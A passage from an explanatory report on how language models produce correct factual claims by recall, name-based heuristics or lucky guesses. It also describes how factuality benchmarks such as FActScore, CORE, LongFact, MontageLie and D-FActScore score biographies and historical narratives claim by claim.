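| Guesswork | Little-known real subjects, with an answer that appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" | "Russia" (the correct answer is Berlin) |
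| Heuristics | Invented subjects, with a consistent answer and one detected shortcut | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" | "Japan" |
| Exact recall | Well-known real subjects, with a consistent and correct answer and no detected shortcut | "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" | "Japan" |

The model predicted "Japan" in each of the last two rows, once for a musical style that it had probably read about and once for a person who doesn't exist. But PRISM can't show how often guesses and heuristics lead to the truth, because the guesswork collection includes wrong answers and there is no right answer about an invented person.

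The counts at the beginning of this report also come from the third criterion. Saynova and colleagues found a possible shortcut for 510 facts: 335 involved the wording of the prompt, 155 the person's name, and 20 both. The model was unlikely to have memorized 365 facts, 172 of which were also among the 510. For 478 of the 1,209 facts, or about 40%, the subject was well known and no shortcut was detected.

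The filters make mistakes in both directions. To check for a revealing name, the researchers asked the model in which country or city the full name is common, and flagged the fact if its answer appeared among the ten most probable responses. A model that had really learned where Astrid Lindgren was born might well respond "Sweden" for that reason, and the filter would then flag a fact that the model knew. This may be part of why they found a name cue for 175 of the 205 facts where they could look for one. (That is 85%, though the paper states 92.5%.)

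The filters also miss shortcuts. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 consistent predictions about invented subjects for which the filters found no cue. For example, it connected the fictional Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

The models' internal states provide better evidence that the routes differ. Saynova and colleagues used *causal tracing*. They disturbed the model's representation of the subject's name to make its answer less probable, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. For exact recall, the most important states were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where earlier researchers had proposed that models look up stored facts. For guesswork, they were in the late layers at the end of the prompt. For heuristics, no single position was decisive.

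In another experiment, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. The probability of the answer fell by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but it barely changed for heuristics. The heuristics result is odd because those answers depend on a name, and the researchers acknowledge that it needs further analysis. The main patterns also appeared in two Llama 2 models from 2023.

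The causal-tracing results for the three kinds of fact completion combined looked much like those for exact recall, even though exact recall made up only a third of the examples. Researchers who studied only correct answers could therefore have concluded that the model was recalling facts throughout.

They then trained a small classifier to identify the scenario from these internal measurements. It was right on 72–78% of the examples, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it misclassified 52 of 250 recalled facts as heuristics. The result is promising, but all the heuristics examples involve invented subjects and all the recall examples involve well-known ones. The classifier may therefore be partly detecting whether a subject is familiar, rather than how the model arrived at the answer.

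### Newer models

Current models have learned far more facts than earlier ones, so they should need to guess less about famous people. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on public figures and found that they recognized nearly all of them. The models were right about gender more than 99.9% of the time and about whether the person was still alive 95–97% of the time. The gender result is weak evidence of memory, because a first name usually reveals gender. To isolate memory, the study paired each real name with invented ones and measured how much more often the models gave the remembered answer for the real name. A model can't remember anything about an invented person, so subtracting the rate for invented names removes much of what the model could have inferred from a similar name.

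*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) excludes such inferences from its scoring. It tests whether a model recognizes a person or project, and its grading model gives credit only for a true, specific fact that the tested model could not have guessed. It gives no credit for a nationality or for an employer that the model could infer from the name, so "born in Sweden" would not show that a model recognized Ekdahl.

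A model can also fail to produce a fact it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each, to separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. Some of the models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts unless they first generated intermediate reasoning. A model can therefore have learned grounds for a claim without using them. It might have learned Ekdahl's birthplace from her obituary, fail to retrieve it, and answer "Sweden" because of her name. The claim would still be true by accident, because the obituary didn't influence the answer.

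None of these studies repeats PRISM's sorting on a current model, so the share of correct answers that now come from shortcuts is unknown. That share should be highest for obscure subjects, where models have the least to recall.

### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and colleagues analyze mathematically how many *arbitrary facts*, as they call them, a model will have to guess. They assume that each question has a fixed set of possible answers, all equally likely to be correct, and that the answer to one question gives no information about any other. They also assume that the training text contains no errors, though it sometimes gives "I don't know" as a response. Birthdays nearly meet these conditions, but nationalities don't, because a model can guess them from names. The result therefore applies to random picks but not to the other ways of guessing.

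The key quantity is the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the training data. If a model's training text contains a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 200 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%.

This rate indicates how much is missing from the training text. If many people turn up only once in a sample, many others probably haven't turned up at all. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new as the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. In the example, about 20% of new questions about birthdays would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, provided that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. This estimate holds even if the model has memorized every birthday it saw once.

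To prove that the model must then make errors, Kalai and colleagues first turn it into a classifier that judges whether a proposed answer is valid. The classifier accepts an answer if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that the model's error rate when it generates answers is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on a test set of half valid answers and half random wrong ones.

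The model's output can't depend on birthdays it has never seen, so we can treat them as if they were picked at random after training. For a person with an unseen birthday, the classifier misjudges the correct date if it rejects every date, and all the wrong dates if it accepts every date. The test gives correct and wrong answers equal total weight, so the classifier is wrong half the time in either case, and accepting only some dates does no better on average. If 20% of the questions are about such people, the classifier's overall error rate is at least about 10%, and the model's own error rate is at least about 20%.

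The full theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the singleton rate, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With *s* = 0.2, a billion examples and no miscalibration, the minimum error rate is 18.9%. With only a million examples it is 7.7%, because the term involving *N* is much larger. The simpler statement that the model will err on at least 20% of birthdays is therefore an approximation that works for very large training sets.

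The miscalibration term, δ, matters even more. A model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors, but it gives that response much more often than it appears in the training text, so δ is large and the theorem allows an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to keep δ small, and that later training should teach models to abstain even if this makes them less calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore explains why a model fresh from pretraining makes things up, but it doesn't show that a chatbot must still do so after later training.

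The singleton rate also doesn't account for every error. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, as expected, since training data repeats them many times. But they have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent these references because they represent the information poorly, not because they lack data.

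In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts were repeated in training. They trained very simple models, which generate each item based only on the one before it, on facts about films, such as the director, the year and two of the actors. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rise was less than one for one, but miscalibration also increased, so this doesn't contradict the theorem. They counted a generated statement as correct if it was true, even if it wasn't in the training data, so any accidentally true statements lowered the measured error rate.

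Larger language models fine-tuned on biographies showed a similar positive relationship. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples to make the models less well calibrated reduced false statements by up to 40%.

### How often a forced guess comes true

The proof also describes a model that memorizes every answer it has seen and, for any other question, picks one of the possible answers at random with equal probability. Kalai and colleagues use this model to show that a calibrated model can come close to the minimum error rate. The example also shows that the chance of a lucky guess depends on the number of possible answers, since a guess among *K* answers is right with probability 1/*K*. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 questions when the model has seen the answers to 800 and guesses the other 200.

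| What the question asks for | Possible answers | Right by luck | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 365 | 0.5 | 199.5 |
| Month of birth | 12 | 16.7 | 183.3 |
| One of two equally likely options | 2 | 100 | 100 |

The model's error rate falls from almost 20% to 10% as the number of options shrinks, even though the gaps in its knowledge stay the same. A model may therefore have a low error rate on a test with few plausible answers because many of its claims are true by accident.

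Real questions fall somewhere between these cases. When Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with no special instructions, it left 63.2% of the questions unanswered and got 16.0% right. When they told it to make its best guess, it left only 1.5% unanswered and got 21.8% right. If the instruction didn't change the answers it was already giving, about 9% of the extra answers were right. Some of the extra answers probably came from weak memories, so the rate for pure guesses may be lower.

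## How biographies and historical narratives are scored claim by claim

A request for Karin Ekdahl's biography gives a model dozens of chances to guess, while a question about her birthplace gives it only one. The request doesn't specify which claims to include, so the model can leave out her birthplace and describe her rugs, or add details that would suit almost any Swedish designer. Whether such guesses raise its score depends on how graders combine their judgments of the individual claims.

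### FActScore step by step

Many current methods build on FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FACTSCORE* (2023). The original version relied on human graders and had five steps:

1. The researchers chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from many countries and ranging from famous to obscure.
2. They gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, and set aside the responses in which the model declined to answer.
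3. Annotators split each biography into claims, starting from a draft list by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.
4. Other annotators compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
5. The researchers calculated the share of supported claims in each biography and averaged these shares.

If a biography *y* contains *n* claims and Wikipedia supports *t* of them, its factual precision is

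*f*(*y*) = *t*/*n*.

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answered. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to these conditions. The method also assumes that each claim is about the person in the prompt. A later variant, D-FActScore, addresses this problem for people who share a name.

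Support from Wikipedia is an imperfect test of whether a claim is true. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. For seven of them, the annotators had to read a whole page to find the problem, which was often that the page didn't mention the claim. One such claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, which he may well have done. Scoring against Wikipedia fails a claim like this even if the model learned it from a good source, but passes a lucky guess that matches the page.

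The "irrelevant" label covers claims that have nothing to do with the request and claims that depend on an earlier unsupported one. If a biography wrongly has Ekdahl opening a studio in Oslo, a claim about how many weavers she employed there is irrelevant. Judging from the published percentages, irrelevant claims still counted toward *n*. For ChatGPT, the breakdown was 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, and the other 14.2% were refusals. Its score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, the total for the three labels. Without the irrelevant claims, the score would have been 64.5%.

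The original results are now mainly of historical interest:

| System | Prompts answered | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

PerplexityAI could search the web, so it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia pages. It cited sources for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation was no sign that a sentence was reliable.

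ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems were also less precise toward the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies start with facts that appear often in training text, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. But nationality is one of the easiest facts to guess from a name, so lucky guesses may account for some of the early precision.

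Human grading cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true. They recommended two variants, and the better one for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. Individual judgments were less reliable than that figure suggests, because it compares averages, in which mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. When ChatGPT judged its own claims without the Wikipedia passages, it estimated its score at 90.1% instead of 58.3%.

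The formula excludes refusals and does not account for how much a biography covers. Two small models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. Readers could reasonably prefer either model, since Alpaca made roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported claims per biography, while Vicuna made roughly 18 and 27.

Refusals can change a score even more. Suppose a model averages 80% on 100 famous people and 16% on 100 obscure ones, for an overall score of 48%. If it declines to write about the obscure people, its score rises to 80%, although its biographies of the famous people are no more accurate. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

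### Eight known facts and twelve guesses

Suppose a model has learned eight true claims about Ekdahl. It can write a short biography with those eight claims, or a longer one that adds 12 guesses, each with a 50% chance of being true. Assume the reference source has enough information to check all 20 claims.

The short biography has a precision of 8/8, or 100%. In the long one, six of the guesses should be true on average, so its expected precision is 14/20, or 70%. The short biography therefore scores higher on precision, but the long one is expected to contain more true claims, 14 compared with 8.

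Six of those 14 true claims are accidental, but the score doesn't show this. A model that had learned 14 true facts and copied six errors from a bad reference book would also get 70%. Scores also vary between biographies. In about 7% of the long ones, at least nine of the 12 guesses are true, which gives a precision of 85% or more.

It might seem from this example that precision always discourages guessing, but that depends on the rest of the biography. Suppose *t* of the *n* claims so far are true and the model adds a guess that is true with probability *p*. The expected precision becomes (*t* + *p*)/(*n* + 1). This is greater than *t*/*n* if

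*n*(*t* + *p*) > *t*(*n* + 1), which simplifies to *p* > *t*/*n*.

A guess therefore raises expected precision only if its chance of being true exceeds the current precision. When every claim so far is true, any uncertain guess lowers the expected score. If the model had instead begun with 20 claims, eight of them true, the same 12 guesses would raise its expected precision from 40% to 14/32, or about 44%.

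The incentive to guess is thus strongest where models know least. ChatGPT scored 16% on the most obscure people, so any guess with better than about a one-in-six chance of being right would have raised its score on average. The spelling-based classifiers described earlier got nationality right nearly half the time from a name alone, so a model could have gained by guessing nationalities the same way.

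Claims that are almost certain to be true raise the precision of any biography that contains an error. If the 20-claim biography of Ekdahl also mentioned ten trivial facts, such as that she was a person and had a career, its expected precision would rise from 70% to 24/30, or 80%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that repeating an obvious fact in different words can inflate scores on FActScore and similar metrics. When they asked ChatGPT to do this for the footballer Adil Rami, it replied that he was a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league. They found that models trained to write like this could easily score above 80% without giving any substantial information.

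Their remedy, also called CORE, selects which claims to check. It never keeps two claims if one follows from the other, and among the possible selections it prefers the most informative. To measure how informative a claim *c* is, the tester lists statements that hold for nearly every subject, such as "is a person" or "is famous". The weight of the claim is then

*w*(*c*) = −log P(*c* | *H*),

where *H* is that list. A claim that is already very likely given the list has a weight near zero, and one that follows from the list drops out. CORE also stops a model from scoring points by listing every possibility. If a text claims that a coin landed both heads and tails, half of it is true, but CORE keeps only the combined claim, which is false.

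Repeating claims seems to raise the scores of ordinary biographies only a little. *DnDScore (2024)*, a study of different ways to split text into claims, used CORE to remove duplicates. This changed FActScores by no more than two percent for all but one of the methods, where the score fell by almost four percent. Inflation is more of a danger when developers train a model to maximize the score, which some researchers have already done.

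CORE might also help with claims that are true only because the model guessed correctly from a person's name. A tester could add "has a Swedish name" to the list for Ekdahl and discard any claim that this makes very likely, such as her birth in Sweden. Jiang and colleagues didn't try this. The change would keep such guesses from raising the score, but it would also discard the birthplace for a model that had learned it from her obituary.

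### Undecidable claims, recall and error counts

Later methods change how graders treat claims they can't check, missing information, or errors. In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a label for claims that a grader can neither confirm nor reject. They tested models on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, selecting ones that had led to many errors or unverifiable claims.

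Their automatic grader first separates factual statements from material such as questions and disclaimers. It then rewrites each statement to make sense on its own, searches Google in five rounds, and labels the statement supported, unsupported or undecidable. A statement can be undecidable because the search finds no clear evidence or because its meaning depends on context. For example, whether the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small" depends on what counts as small.

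The results go into a hallucination score, for which lower is better:

*H* = (*U* + 0.5*D*)/√*V*,

where *U* is the number of unsupported statements, *D* the number of undecidable ones and *V* the total number checked. An undecidable statement thus counts as half an error. Llama 3.1 405B did no better on precision than the smaller 70B version, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute to its more subjective answers, since these produced more undecidable statements.

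A correct birthplace for Ekdahl counts as supported if a web page confirms it and as half an error if the information isn't online, whether the model guessed it or learned it from a printed book. The label therefore shows what a search could confirm, which may have little to do with the model's basis for the claim.

Dividing by √*V* penalizes long answers with errors more than precision does. An answer twice as long with the same error rate has a hallucination score about 1.4 times as high. Another guess lowers the score only if its chance of being false is less than about half the current error rate. If two of ten statements are false, for example, a guess needs about a 90% chance of being true to improve the score, compared with 80% under precision.

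LongFact, a 2024 benchmark with 2,280 prompts for long answers, rewards coverage as well as precision. Its score, F1@K, uses a target number of true claims, *K*. With precision *P* = *t*/*n* and recall *R* = *t*/*K*, capped at 1, the score is the harmonic mean

F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

As long as the answer has no more than *K* true claims, this simplifies to 2*t*/(*n* + *K*). A further guess then raises the expected score if *p* > *t*/(*n* + *K*), which is half the current score. With *K* = 64, the short biography of Ekdahl scores 16/72, or 22%, and the long one is expected to score 28/84, or 33%. Adding a guess to the short biography raises its expected score if the guess has better than a one-in-nine chance of being true. With *K* = 8, the short biography scores 100% and the long one about 82%, so which biography scores higher depends on *K*.

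Both LongFact scores in Bang and colleagues' summary use high targets. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with *K* = 64 and 66.4 with *K* = 178. At the higher target, further guesses could have raised its score even if each had only about a one-in-three chance of being true. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with *K* = 64, which implies that its answers contained fewer true claims than GPT-4 Turbo's.

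Other tests count only errors. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked models for a biography of its author, a software researcher who isn't widely known. He marked every false statement himself and, as the subject, could judge claims that no public source covers. He reports testing 29 models, though his full table lists 33. Of those, 13 made no errors, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, while gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

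The errors look much like wrong guesses. Monperrus finished his PhD in 2008, but three models gave the year as 2007 and two as 2009. Two of the models that gave 2007 also named the wrong university, with one choosing Lille and the other Bordeaux instead of Rennes 1. If a model had guessed 2008 on the same basis, he would not have marked the year as an error.

Counting errors also gives a model no credit for including more information. The shortest biography, by GPT-5-nano, contained no errors, and the longest, by gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times as long. Monperrus graded one response per model about one person, so a single correctly guessed year could change a model's rank. He also had language models look for the errors he had already found, and the best one, Gemini 3 Pro, did this well. But this approach can't find new errors, let alone true claims that the model had no grounds for.

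*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) denies credit for some details that are right by luck. Its questions ask for an overview of a subject that includes three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. A program first compares the whole response with a description of the subject. If the two are too different, the response gets no points, even if some details are right. A model that described Ekdahl as a tennis player might get nothing for correctly adding that she was born in Sweden.

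This check agreed with human judgments 79% of the time, and a response can pass it by getting only the general picture right. If the response passes, each correct fact earns a point, while a refusal earns one point. Suppose a model has a chance *q* of passing the check and a chance *p* of guessing each of three facts correctly. Answering then has a higher expected score than refusing if 3*pq* > 1. If the model has even odds on each fact, its chance of passing must be greater than two in three.

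The table applies the simpler scores to the two biographies of Ekdahl. For the hallucination score and the error count, lower is better.

| Score | 8 known claims | With 12 guesses added (expected) | When a further guess improves the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 100% | 70% | Its chance of being true exceeds the current precision |
| Number of true claims | 8 | 14 | It has any chance of being true |
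| F1@64 | 22% | 33% | Its chance of being true exceeds half the current score |
| Hallucination score | 0 | 1.34 | Its chance of being false is below about half the current error rate |
| Number of errors | 0 | 6 | Never |

The hallucination score in the table assumes that the grader labels every false guess as unsupported. All five scores count a true guess the same as a true claim that the model learned.

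### True statements in a false story

The order of events matters in a historical narrative. Suppose a mill cut wages, its weavers went on strike, and Ekdahl then resigned as its designer. If a model wrote that Ekdahl resigned, the weavers went on strike, and the mill cut wages, readers would probably conclude that her resignation set off the strike and that the mill cut wages to punish the strikers. But a grader who split the text into three undated claims would find all three supported and give it a precision of 100%.

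*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts built from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. For each summary, GPT-4o-mini listed the events in order, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a smooth new account in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike's violence leads to a breakup, after which Amy goes out with John. In the rearranged version, her outing with John seems to provoke the violence.

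To control the difficulty, the program counted how many pairs of events were in the wrong order and divided by the total number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Five events make ten pairs, of which eight or nine are in the wrong order at the easiest level and only one at the hardest. Human annotators checked 200 of the rearranged texts and judged that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

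Zheng and colleagues then tested whether automatic graders scored the original summaries higher than the rearranged ones, using a measure on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. FActScore got 50.45, barely better than chance. The best claim-by-claim or sentence-by-sentence method got 56.63. GPT-4o-mini did better when it read the whole text at once, but it still got only 64.23, and 58.57 at the hardest level.

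The source texts were fiction, and the graders were small or older models, so a current model that reads the whole text may do much better. But FActScore fails mainly because it splits the text into separate claims, after which the grader can no longer check their order.

Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which checks the order of events as well as individual claims. They report that it outperforms existing claim-by-claim methods by over 8%. But a model can also get the order right by luck. If it has learned three events but not their order, a random arrangement is correct one time in six. It can improve on that by following common patterns, such as wage cuts coming before strikes. A grader who checks the order would then give it credit for a sequence it never learned.

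A writer may have good grounds for every statement in a rearranged text but none for the story the statements suggest. Checking the order of the statements helps with such texts, but it does little to expose claims that are true only by accident, since these can appear in a story that is correct overall.

Historical narratives also leave a lot of room for stock details. A model that has learned only that an army besieged a certain town can add that food ran short, disease spread and the defenders quarreled. Suppose it adds five such details, each true of 80% of sieges. On average, four of them should be true, and if the details are independent, about a third of these narratives will have all five right (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But hunger and disease often occur together, so perfect scores would probably be more common.

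A claim-by-claim grader can't distinguish such a narrative from one written by a model that learned about this particular siege. Under the precision rule, adding the stock details would also raise the expected score of any narrative whose precision was below 80%. Asking for specifics, such as the date the food ran out, would make lucky answers much rarer.

### Two benchmarks of historical writing

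In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested whether models repeat distorted accounts of the past. They collected 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions, mostly from the 20th and 21st centuries. For each event, they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account of the kind governments or political movements have promoted.

They then requested 11 kinds of text about each event, including textbook chapters, museum labels and social media posts, for a total of 5,500 prompts. Five small and medium-sized models responded. Three other models judged, by majority vote, whether each response was closer to the factual account. If it wasn't, they also rated it on a four-point scale, from full endorsement of the revisionist version to a mostly factual account with minor flaws.

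With neutral prompts, the share of responses that failed the first test ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. When the prompts explicitly asked for the revisionist version, the share ranged from 80.7% to 96.9%. These higher rates mostly measure how readily models follow such instructions, so they are weak evidence about the models' factual knowledge.

Under neutral prompts, most of the models failed most often by leaving out or softening the worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". This accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures. Grok-3-mini more often treated the factual and revisionist accounts as equally valid. Few of the failures endorsed the revisionist account outright.

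Factual precision is poorly suited to catching omissions. If a model leaves the killings out of its account of a massacre, the remaining claims can all be true. Min and colleagues give a milder example, a biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision but never explains how she regained her place in the succession and became queen. Ortu and colleagues' approach can reveal such gaps because it compares the model's account with a complete one.

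But their approach doesn't detect luck. One prompt asked for a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. This was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. The model wrote about a burst dam that swept away villages and killed hundreds of people. It added that the accident showed the human cost of rapid industrialization and the need for safety measures, which could apply to almost any industrial disaster. The judges could tell this label was wrong because the model had invented the main event. But if a model had guessed that the accident involved an explosion and contaminated villages, its label would have been closer to the factual account and probably passed.

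The results also depend on how the researchers chose and summarized the events. No professional historians took part, and seven countries account for 84.2% of the entries. In a check of 30 responses, the judges' majority verdict matched that of five human raters 86.2% of the time. This suggests that the judges applied the comparison reasonably well, but the check didn't test whether the reference accounts were fair.

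Historians played a much larger role in the benchmark in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It covers the Chinese imperial examination, which was used to select government officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions and reference answers using 125 works, including Qing dynasty documents and modern scholarship. Each question requires a model to explain terms, describe facts, reason about historical developments or write an examination essay in the style of the period. One question is how inspecting candidates at the entrance helped to prevent cheating under the Qing.

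The historians also wrote 10,891 scoring rubrics, an average of about 27 per question. Each rubric describes something an answer should contain and assigns it points. An answer earns three points for presenting a fact, four for supporting a conclusion with historical evidence, and five for connecting the views of different scholars. A judging model, DeepSeek-R1, checks which rubrics the answer meets. The score is the points earned minus any penalties, divided by the maximum possible, with a minimum of zero.

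Gao and colleagues tested 18 models. Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode did best on the first three tasks, scoring 28.14 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored just under 27 and GPT-5.2 between 11 and 14, depending on its mode. The questions are also very hard for people. In a comparison with about 20 history professors and doctoral students, the best models scored about 34, while the experts averaged 29.33 from memory and 60.67 when they could consult references. Models did much better on the essays, where Qwen3-Max reached 87.08.

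This benchmark goes further than FActScore in handling disagreement among sources. Its reference answers list competing views on unsettled questions, and answers can earn points for connecting the views of different scholars. Models were particularly weak at making these connections. Most met between 2% and 12% of the rubrics for this, and none met more than about 23%. But the historians discarded questions that were too contested to score stably, so the benchmark leaves out the most difficult disagreements.

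Disagreement between sources can also make lucky guesses more likely. If two chronicles give different years for an event and the grader accepts either, a model that guesses the year has two chances of being right. Asking it to name both chronicles and explain the conflict would better show what it had learned.

Some of the rubrics reward a model for such evidence, and the penalties discourage it from inventing any. A model loses five points for a fabricated source and three for quoting a Classical Chinese text without a proper citation. If it guesses a fact correctly but makes up a source, it gains three points and loses five. If it states the same fact without a source, it still gains the three points but gets none for evidence. About 59% of the rubrics concern the presentation of facts, compared with about 7% for reasoning from evidence, so a model can still earn many points from guessed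 facts.

The penalties work only if the judging model recognizes an invented source. DeepSeek-R1's scores had an average correlation of 0.77 with those of human experts on a sample of 50 questions, but this doesn't show how often it caught invented sources. Even a real source doesn't prove that the answering model learned the fact from it, since the model can guess the fact and then name a well-known work where a historian would expect to find it.

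## Whom a generated claim is about

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in 1970. The biography fits neither man, but FActScore scores it 100% because each claim matches one of the two pages.

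"Hanley died in 1970" is true of the coach and false of the swimmer, so a grader must first decide which man the claim is about. That man is the claim's *referent*. Graders often leave this choice implicit, which does little harm when the subject has an unusual name. But when several people share a name, a grader can accept a false claim about one of them because it is true of another.

### Grading one person at a time

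Chiang and Lee propose a modified score, D-FActScore, which has four steps:

1. Split the text into claims, as FActScore does.
2. Group the claims. Two claims belong together if a reader who knew nothing about the subject might think they were about the same individual.
3. Link each group to the one real person who matches it best.
4. Check every claim in the group against that person's Wikipedia page and no other.

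If a text contains *n* claims in *N* groups, and the linked page supports *t*ᵢ of the claims in group *i*, then

D-FActScore = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ′)/*n*, where *n*′ = *N*.

The Hanley biography reads like the life of one man, so all its claims form one group. The grader has to check them against either the swimmer's page or the coach's, so one of the two years fails the check. A text that keeps namesakes apart loses no points. One generated text described Joseph F. Smith, a church president born in 1838, and then Joseph F. Smith, a Pennsylvania politician born in 1920. Readers can tell that these are two men, so the claims form two groups, and the text scored 87% on both measures.

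To test models on shared names, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a set of 500 names drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the subjects that share a name. Each name belongs to 4.6 subjects on average. For each name, a search program retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, and the model had to write a biography using only those passages. The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the model often had enough information to tell the people apart.

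Human annotators graded 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Individuals a reader would see | Real people described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per text. Llama's biographies nearly always read as if they were about one person, although they often combined details from two or more. Llama scored 2.9 points higher than Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama's tendency to copy sentences from the passages, which kept individual claims accurate but did not distinguish between the people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person it found.

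All three models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. But the flaw in FActScore doesn't depend on the model, and it isn't limited to biographies. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models documents about different people with the same name and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. The models often gave answers that merged the people or left unclear which one was meant.

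Chiang and Lee also automated their score. Their program links each group of claims to the person whose retrieved passages support the most of them. It gave Llama a D-FActScore of 86.4%, eight points above the human figure, but its FActScore for Llama was within a point of the human one. This may be because the annotators decided who the central figure was, while the program chose the page that produced the highest score.

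Choosing the best match also rewards guessing. Suppose five people share a name, and a model makes three independent guesses, each with a 20% chance of being true of any given person. The same guesses have an expected precision of 20% if the grader picks one person in advance, about 48% if the grader picks whichever person fits best, and about 67% if each guess can match any of the five, as in FActScore.

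### Four ways to choose the referent

A grader could take a claim to be about the person the user asked about, the person the description fits best, the person a reader would think it was about, or the person described in the training text behind the claim. These are often, but not always, the same person.

Suppose a user who has just seen one of Karin Ekdahl's rugs asks a model who Karin Ekdahl was. The model answers: "The tennis player Karin Ekdahl was born in Gothenburg, moved to Oslo in 1950 and died in 1988." Three women had that name:

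- The designer was born in Gothenburg, never moved abroad and died in 1979.
- The tennis player was born in Lund, never moved abroad and died in 1988.
- A novelist was born in Gothenburg, moved to Oslo in 1950 and died in 1988.

The model took the tennis career from an article about the player, the birthplace from the designer's obituary and the move from a review of the novelist's work. It guessed the year of death.

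| Claim | Person asked about (designer) | Best fit (novelist) | Reader's understanding (tennis player) | Training text behind the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played tennis | False | False | True | True of the player |
| Born in Gothenburg | True | True | False | True of the designer |
| Moved to Oslo in 1950 | False | True | False | True of the novelist |
| Died in 1988 | False | True | True | No referent |
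| Factual precision | 25% | 75% | 50% | 100% of three claims |

FActScore would give this answer 100%, since each claim is true of at least one Karin Ekdahl. The automatic D-FActScore would give it 75%, because it groups claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then links the group to the person the claims fit best. An annotator who took the tennis player to be the central figure would give it 50%. The guess about 1988 counts as false, true by luck or impossible to grade, depending on the scoring rule.

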